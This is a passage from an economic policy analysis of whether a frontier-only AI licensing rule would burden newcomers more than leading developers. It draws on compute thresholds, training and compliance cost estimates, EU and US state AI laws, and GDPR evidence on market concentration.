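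Developers below the licensing threshold would pay nothing and might gain a little, since their larger competitors would have a new expense. But they would still have to compete with one another. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) described the market behind the frontier as dynamic and competitive, with many open-source models, so an exempt developer would probably pass most of its savings on to customers. It could also lose customers if hospitals or banks treated a licence as a mark of quality and bought only licensed models.

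Businesses that build products on another company's model would not need to apply for a licence. They would bear the costs of licensing through their supplier's prices, and how much they paid would depend on how many suppliers they could choose from. Altman told Booker that people often could not believe how much technology OpenAI's API gave them for so little money. If licensing left only two or three suppliers, those prices might not last. Vipra and Korinek also feared that the makers of leading models would extend their power into the markets their customers serve. A start-up selling legal software built on GPT-4, for example, could find OpenAI offering a similar product while controlling the model the start-up relied on. And if the agency withdrew the supplier's licence, the start-up would suddenly lose its product without having broken any rule.

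### Delay, refusal and the edge of the line

Companies that need a license must pay for tests and lawyers, and waiting for approval adds to their costs. During the wait, a leading company can keep selling its previous model, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell and must still pay its staff. The newcomer may also wait longer. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft, notes that companies with many products tend to get approval faster and with less evidence. An agency learns how far it can trust a company by dealing with it, and it has no such experience with a newcomer.

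Suppose, again with invented figures, that a leader and a newcomer each expect a new model to be worth 30 per cent more than it costs to train:

| | Leading company | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Tests and paperwork | $5 million | $5 million |
| Waiting | 3 months at $10 million: $30 million | 6 months at $2 million: $12 million |
| Total cost | $1,035 million | $117 million |
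| Value of the model if approved | $1,300 million | $130 million |
| Chance of approval | 98% | 90% |
| Expected value | $1,274 million | $117 million |
| Expected profit without the rule | $300 million | $30 million |
| Expected profit with the rule | $239 million | $0 |

The leader loses $61 million, about twice the newcomer's $30 million, but that is a fifth of the leader's expected profit, while the newcomer loses its entire expected profit. An investor choosing between the two would have no reason to fund the newcomer. The example somewhat overstates both losses because it treats a refused model as worthless, when a developer might be able to fix the model and apply again.

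More than half of the newcomer's loss comes from its longer wait and lower chance of approval. With the leader's three-month wait and 98 per cent chance, it would expect a profit of $16.4 million. A reliable timetable and clear tests would therefore help a newcomer more than a discount on the fees.

A licensing threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If the threshold is $100 million in training costs, a $99 million run needs no licence, while a $101 million run brings $5 million in compliance costs and months of waiting. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, published by Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns against regulation, argued that a small start-up would have no incentive to grow past the size at which such costs begin. That objection applies better to a law based on company size than to Altman's threshold, which depended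 on the model. A developer trying to catch up with the frontier will also usually need a training run far above the threshold, so the extra $5 million is unlikely to deter it. The incentive matters most to developers who would have been content with a cheaper model anyway.

### When a costly rule is profitable

A rule can cost a company money and still raise its profits, if it weakens competitors enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out the condition for a market with one dominant company and many small rivals. Suppose a rule makes each additional sale more expensive for the rivals. They sell less, and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost:

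A / M < 1 / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))

A is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, and M is the increase in the rivals' cost of supplying one more unit. The dominant company's market share is s. If the price rises by 1 per cent, customers buy e per cent less and rivals offer f per cent more.

For a dominant company with 60 per cent of the market, if e is 1 and f is 2, the right-hand side is about 0.44. If the rule adds a dollar to the rivals' cost of each extra unit, the dominant company profits as long as its own average cost rises by less than 44 cents. If customers can easily do without the product, e is larger and the company has less room to profit. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) added that such strategies can work even for a company without market power in the usual sense.

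Some AI safety duties fit this model. Checking requests for signs of misuse adds a small cost to each one, and a company that already has good software for it may pay less per request than its rivals. A dangerous-capability evaluation, however, costs the same whether the model goes on to answer a thousand questions or a billion, so it does not directly make rivals raise their prices. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, pointed out that the earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost helps a leading company mainly by persuading rivals to leave the market or never enter it.

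For a fixed cost the condition is simpler. A leading company gains if

(reduction in the chance of entry) × (profit it would lose to the entrant) > its own cost of complying

In the example above, the rule costs the leader $61 million. Suppose the newcomer would certainly enter without the rule and certainly stay out with it. If the newcomer's entry would take $200 million of the leader's profit, the rule leaves the leader $139 million better off. But if four leading companies would share that loss equally, keeping the newcomer out saves each of them only $50 million, while complying costs each $61 million. The rule would then leave each company $11 million worse off.

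A near-monopolist therefore has more to gain from licensing than one of several close competitors. OpenAI was somewhere in between in 2023. Vipra and Korinek called it the clear market leader but judged Google's latest model to be close to GPT-4. OpenAI had more to lose from delay than a company with a secure monopoly, because customers could switch to Google while waiting for OpenAI's next model.

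Leading companies can also profit from a rule that gives none of them an advantage over the others. Salop and Scheffman showed that costs which rise equally for everyone can raise a whole industry's profits if barriers to entry already protect it, customers are not very sensitive to price, and the cost of an extra unit rises by more than the average cost. A one-off audit again fails the last condition. Safety rules could also benefit both the companies and their customers if they made customers trust AI more and buy more of it. The leaders' profits are therefore poor evidence that a rule is bad, and they don't show why OpenAI proposed it.

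### How the design of the rule changes who pays

Requiring registration instead of a licence would help newcomers most. If filing a notice cost $500,000 and the developer did not have to wait for approval, the newcomer in the example would expect to make $29.5 million, almost as much as without any rule. Altman's written testimony left this option open. Under registration, however, the government would give up the power to stop a dangerous model in advance. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggested that governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on submitting to oversight. That would make the rule much easier to enforce, but a newcomer that failed to qualify could not begin training its model.

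If the threshold rises with the frontier, crossing it stays expensive, so F remains small in comparison. Congress could get a similar result by setting the threshold in dollars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Under such a rule, an F of $5 million could never exceed 5 per cent of training costs. In both cases, though, the law would stop covering a dangerous model once it became cheap to build.

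A revenue test would protect newcomers more directly, because a company with no sales would be exempt however much it spent on training, but it would also exempt some very rich companies. Elon Musk announced his AI company xAI in July 2023, and *Certified Safe* noted that investors valued it at $24 billion by the following May. A company like that can afford a safety evaluation long before it has much revenue. A spending test would fit the purpose better, because it measures what a developer can afford when it trains the model.

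The government could also pay for the tests. *Certified Safe* described the problem for small companies as fairly easy to solve with subsidies and extra help from the agency, and suggested funding the subsidies from fees on applicants. Such fees provided $2.4 billion of the Food and Drug Administration's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. But in the example, paying the newcomer's $5 million testing bill would raise its expected profit only from zero to $5 million, because waiting and the risk of refusal cost it more than the tests do. The extra help would matter more than the subsidy if it led to quicker and more predictable decisions. An AI agency funded by fees rather than taxes would depend on a handful of companies for its budget, and might hesitate to refuse them.

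Leading companies could gain the most from helping to write the standards. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company that wants it almost nothing. OpenAI, for instance, would save money if the official evaluations resembled its existing ones, while a newcomer with a different kind of model would have to build new tests or change its design. This could happen without bad intent. In June 2023 Altman named four companies, including OpenAI, whose engineers were working on standardised evaluations, and an agency in a hurry would naturally start with those. *Certified Safe* also suggested that the regulator obtain automated evaluations from the developers it trusts most, to save on staff. The agency could limit the advantage by publishing the tests and the software to run them, so that a newcomer could check its model before applying.

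A similar problem arises if the government relies on cloud companies to check who is training large models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warned that more requirements for these companies and their customers could keep smaller firms out and concentrate power in the largest cloud providers. Those providers include Microsoft and Google, which both have a stake in frontier models, so a newcomer might have to show its training plans to a competitor to rent chips. The paper suggested that bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology set the standards and help develop open-source tools, which would let smaller cloud companies meet the requirements too.

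### Which side would carry more?

The best argument that the leaders would bear more of the cost is that OpenAI and Google would have to submit every new frontier model to the agency, while thousands of other developers would never deal with it. The leaders would pay more in total and lose the most from a delay, because they have the most customers waiting. A company that can spend $100 million on training can afford another $5 million for licensing. Chip prices and the shortage of skilled researchers are much more likely than the licence to keep a newcomer from reaching the frontier. Vipra and Korinek found that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly even without regulation, because training is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap.

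This argument depends on the licensing threshold staying near the frontier, so that only expensive models cross it, and on the agency deciding quickly and treating unknown companies much like familiar ones. Altman did not promise either condition, and in June he called the protection of smaller firms an "open question" in the design of a licensing system.

The argument that a frontier-only rule would burden newcomers more than leading companies depends on the firms approaching the frontier. Firms far below it are exempt but do not threaten OpenAI, which can afford to comply. The rule would be hardest on a company that has raised just enough money to compete and has no record to show the agency. Such companies also matter most for competition, since the leaders have less reason to keep prices low if no one can catch up. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published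 the week of the hearing, argued on similar grounds that licensing could cement the dominance of Google and OpenAI, and that Congress might do better to wait a year or two.

A frontier-only rule protects leading companies from newcomers only if it stops some that could afford to train a model above the threshold. Those newcomers must also need such a model to compete, which is doubtful if customers are content with cheaper models slightly behind the frontier. xAI raised billions of dollars within a year, so a licence costing a few million would hardly have stopped it. A company with $100 million and one chance to train a competitive model is far more vulnerable. If the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, more companies like that will cross it every year, and the rule Altman wanted to apply to OpenAI and Google will increasingly apply to smaller companies.

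## What coverage and cost figures show

Altman told the senators that few companies would be able to train frontier models. On the day he testified, only OpenAI was publicly known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's PaLM 2, announced six days earlier, came closest. CNBC reported that it had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A licence required above 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have applied only to OpenAI, and its rivals would have needed one only for their next models. No company would have needed a licence at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold Biden chose five months later.

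### Developers above the lines by mid-2025

Two years later, Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ had 33 entries from twelve developers:

| Developer | Founded | Models above 10²⁵ | First one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | 8 | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Google | 1998 | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 5 | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 |
| Inflection | 2022 | 2 | Inflection-2, 2023 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 2019 | 2 | GLM-4, 2024 |
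| Mistral | 2023 | 2 | Mistral Large, 2024 |
| Meta | 2004 | 2 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | 2 | Grok-2, 2024 |
| Nvidia | 1993 | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 |
| ByteDance | 2012 | 1 | Doubao-pro, 2024 |
| Aramco | 1933 | 1 | Metabrain, 2024 |
| Huawei | 1987 | 1 | Pangu Ultra, 2025 |

Nine of the twelve companies first crossed the threshold after the end of 2023. Five of those nine were large companies that could easily have afforded a licence: Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The other four were start-ups: Anthropic, Zhipu, Mistral and xAI. Mistral and xAI, both founded in 2023, are the youngest of the twelve.

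Newcomers reached GPT-4's scale without a licensing law, so the list cannot show how many would have done so under one. Inflection's history somewhat supports the view that other costs matter more than the cost of licensing. The company had raised over a billion dollars and needed nobody's permission, yet four months after it announced Inflection-2, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

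The first model in Epoch's data above the higher threshold, Biden's 10²⁶ operations, is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 after using about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train it. Musk had announced xAI two months after the Senate hearing. If Congress had required licences above Biden's threshold, the first applicant might well have been a newcomer rather than OpenAI or Google.

That conclusion depends on estimates that may be wrong. Epoch lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but calls the figure speculative. It estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in the same month as Grok-3, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried that method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that factor, the true figure is 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵,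 but it could not rule out that they were above it.

A licensing agency would do better because it could demand the developer's own records, but it would still have to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the existing European and American thresholds rely on figures developers report themselves.

A licensing threshold of 10²⁵ operations would also have exempted open-source developers at first. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models trained with more than 10²³ operations, 38 of which could be downloaded. Of those 38, 86 per cent had used less than 10²⁴ operations, and the largest, Falcon 180B, had used 3.8 × 10²⁴, so none would have needed a licence. Open-weight models first crossed the threshold in June 2024, thirteen months after the hearing, when Nvidia published the weights of Nemotron-4 340B. Meta followed with Llama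 3.1 405B in July.

### Forecasts to 2030

The number of models above the compute thresholds should rise quickly if the thresholds stay fixed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was between 2010 and 2024, and counts how many models exceed a given threshold.

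| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶, start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶, 2030 | Largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

In the median scenario, developers would train about 205 models above the threshold in three years, or more than one a week. An agency built for a few companies that each apply once or twice a year could not keep up. The number of applications could be even higher, because Epoch counts only notable models and treats a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one.

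*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148. For 10²⁵, the range is 103 to 306. These figures count models, and the number of companies would be much smaller. In Epoch's list, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, and the average is just under three per developer. As a rough guess, 81 models at that ratio would come from about thirty companies, which is too many for all of them to be the giants that Altman had in mind.

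If the threshold instead moved with the frontier, staying at a tenth of the largest training run to date, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed it until 2028. Epoch's median forecast for a similar definition is 11 new models in 2030, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56. An agency could handle about a dozen applications a year.

### What a frontier model costs to train

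*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent range of 2.0 to 2.9. For GPT-4 and Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while electricity made up 2 to 6 per cent of the total. If the trend continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

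*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites training costs from Epoch's database of $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Renting the chips to train Grok-3 would have cost about $320 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, which is consistent with Epoch's figure.

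Company statements are less reliable, because a developer that is raising money has reasons to cite large sums. Amodei said that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million, and predicted that frontier models in 2024 would cost around $1 billion to train. Anthropic later indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Sonnet was not Anthropic's largest type of model, so this does not refute the prediction, but it shows that a company could stay competitive for much less.

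Mistral spent even less. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that Mistral Large had cost under €20 million to train. Epoch estimates that its training used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the European threshold.

### Estimates of the cost of compliance

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what any of the new AI laws costs a frontier developer. There are only forecasts, and the two that deal most directly with frontier models come from organisations with a position on regulation:

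| Who estimated | Which rules | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | High-risk systems in the draft AI Act | €20,000–30,000 for documentation; about €330,000 for quality management | Official forecast |
| California | State regulations on automated decisions | $21,874–32,810 per business in the first year | Official forecast |
| The Future Society, 2023 | European Parliament's draft duties for foundation models | €0.8–1.4 million per model | Forecast by a group that wanted stricter rules |
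| American Enterprise Institute | New York's RAISE Act as first passed | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year | Answers from language models, published by a critic of the law |

Neither official forecast covers frontier models. The European Commission made its assessment before legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. California requires a cost assessment when a state agency writes a major regulation, but not when the legislature passes a law such as SB 53, its 2025 act on frontier AI.

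The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It assumed that each model would need five extra employees for at least three months of internal evaluation, at San Francisco salaries, as well as outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system. Adding up its figures gives these totals:

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance | Share of investment |
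|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows about 33-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. The Future Society reasonably assumed much of this pattern, for example by giving documentation the same cost for every model. The compliance cost is therefore largely fixed, and as a share of investment it is nineteen times as high for the smallest model as for the largest.

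The Future Society called the costs negligible and recommended stricter rules from 10²⁴ upwards. That conclusion owes a lot to how it measured investment. It counted the full price of buying the chips, although a developer can use them again for the next model. This is why it put GPT-4 at €457 million, about twelve times Epoch's $41 million, which includes only the part of the chips' working life that the training used up. A newcomer is more likely to rent. Measured against different costs for a model near 10²⁵, the same €0.98 million looks like this:

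| Cost of the model | Amount | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying all the hardware and paying staff for a year (The Future Society) | €234 million | 0.4% |
| Training Mistral Large (Mensch) | under €20 million | at least 5% |
| Renting chips for the final run only (Heim and Koessler) | $7 million | about 15% |

The 15 per cent figure is too pessimistic, since no company can build such a model without staff and experiments. Five per cent is fairer for an efficient newcomer, though still more than ten times The Future Society's figure. A cost of that size would be unwelcome, but it would not stop a company that could afford the training.

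Two other assumptions probably make the estimate too low for a newcomer. The Future Society counted only the cost of evaluations beyond companies' existing testing, and a new company might have no testing team to build on. It also had to guess the price of outside evaluation from industries such as cars and medical devices, because academics and non-profits were doing most of the work on AI. However, it allowed for a company failing the first outside evaluation and paying for a second, which raises the estimate.

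The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, used leading language models to estimate from the text of New York's RAISE Act how many hours of work it would require. The estimate of 1,070 to 2,810 hours comes to between $98,000 and $256,000 at $91.14 an hour, the rate California's assessment used for software developers. Lawyers would cost several times as much. AEI had tested the method on three other AI bills and found that the models' figures were often close to official ones, though the models' estimates of continuing costs were higher. The official figures were also forecasts, and according to AEI, California's assessors based part of theirs on their own understanding of how the rules would change companies' work. The test therefore shows that language models can reproduce official forecasts, but it doesn't establish whether those forecasts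 are accurate.

Even the highest of these cost estimates is small for a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the estimates are even roughly correct, the cost of paperwork and testing alone would keep very few developers from training frontier models.

### What the European and American laws cover

The European Union has the widest law. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These extra duties normally begin at 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, which is a form of registration rather than licensing.

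European officials gained enforcement powers a year after the duties began. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models, can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This is close to the power to revoke licences that Altman proposed, but officials can use it only once they have a reason to intervene.

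The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and independent evaluation, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That is more than twice the number of developers on Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The lighter European duties apply to developers far below the frontier, whom OpenAI had wanted to spare burdens such as licences and audits.

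California and New York set their line at 10²⁶ and add a test of company size:

| | European Union | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | $500 million for the strictest duties |
| Main duties above the line | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | Much the same as California |
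| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcement from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Permission needed before release | No | No | No |

In both states, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties, mainly publishing a report on each new model. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York applies its most onerous requirements, and the civil enforcement attached to them, only to large developers. New York also requires developers to register with the state.

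xAI would be a good test of the revenue rule. It had small sales of its own when it trained Grok-3, but California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and Musk also controlled the social network X. xAI would therefore probably have counted as large. An independent start-up with the same model and the same sales would not.

The laws also differ on companies that modify other developers' models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning takes around 1 per cent of the original compute, so almost nobody who fine-tunes a model will exceed that share.

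The American texts are less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. But both states count the compute used for later fine-tuning, together with the original model's compute, toward the 10²⁶ threshold. Under a literal reading, a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model already above the threshold might become a frontier developer. It would have only the lighter duties until its revenue reached $500 million.

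The European threshold covers more companies than its supporters expected in 2023, when The Future Society could find two developers above it. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. Based on Epoch's mid-2025 figures, the higher threshold would have covered Grok-3 and perhaps one or two other models, instead of 33.

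### Why these laws say little about the cost of a licence

American legislators removed several of the costlier requirements before these laws took their present form. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 per cent after that. For a training run with $100 million in computing costs, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

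SB 53 allows 15 days for incident reports and limits each fine to $1 million. The version considered by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) in August still contained auditing requirements, but legislators removed them before the final vote. New York cut its maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the original maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

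The largest cost of a licence is waiting for a decision that may be a refusal, and none of these laws imposes that wait. The Future Society assumed that a frontier developer spends €41 million a year on staff. At that rate, about nine days of waiting would cost as much in salaries as the group's entire compliance estimate for a model at 10²⁵ FLOP. A three-month wait would cost more than €10 million, not counting idle chips or lost customers.

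The published estimates are therefore best read as a minimum cost for what OpenAI proposed. They are reasonable evidence that developers near the frontier could afford testing and documentation, but almost no evidence of what delay or refusal would cost. Observing the present laws won't reveal much about those costs either, even if the laws are well enforced, because none of them makes a developer wait.

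### What happened to competition under the GDPR

Data protection law provides better evidence of how a costly rule can change a market, because researchers could observe the same companies before and after it took effect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, limits how organisations may collect and share personal data, and applies to small companies as well as large ones.

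Most websites use outside technology vendors for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors. A vendor that handles visitors' data can expose the website to legal trouble. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began. One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU residents had fallen by 15 per cent.

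The websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. An earlier draft, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), reported that this raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17 per cent. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. A market with ten equal companies scores 0.10, and a 17 per cent rise would bring it to 0.117, about the same as a market with eight or nine equal companies. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, so the GDPR is a more likely cause than an unrelated trend.

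By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Websites may have hurriedly cut vendors before the deadline and taken them back when few fines followed. If so, the changes measured in the study reflected fear of enforcement as much as the cost of compliance.

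In a second study, the same researchers used data from Adobe Analytics, a service that counts websites' visitors and sales. Goldberg explained that such data is hard to interpret because recorded visits can fall when fewer people come or when fewer people agree to let the website record them. The vendor study largely avoids this problem, since the researchers could see directly which vendors a page used.

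The 17 per cent figure is still a poor guide to the effects of a frontier-only licence. The GDPR had no high threshold to exempt small vendors, whereas Altman's rule would have exempted most small developers. Many vendors also competed to do similar jobs, and a website could easily remove one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a business that has built its product on one of these models cannot replace it as easily.

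The websites' behaviour may be a better guide to AI licensing than the number. They had to judge which suppliers were legally safe, and many kept the big, well-known ones. A bank that buys AI services would face a similar choice if an agency could suddenly withdraw a supplier's licence. It might well choose OpenAI or Google over a newcomer with an equally good model and a valid licence, because it thought the agency was less likely to withdraw theirs. The newcomer would then lose customers even if its licence had been free.
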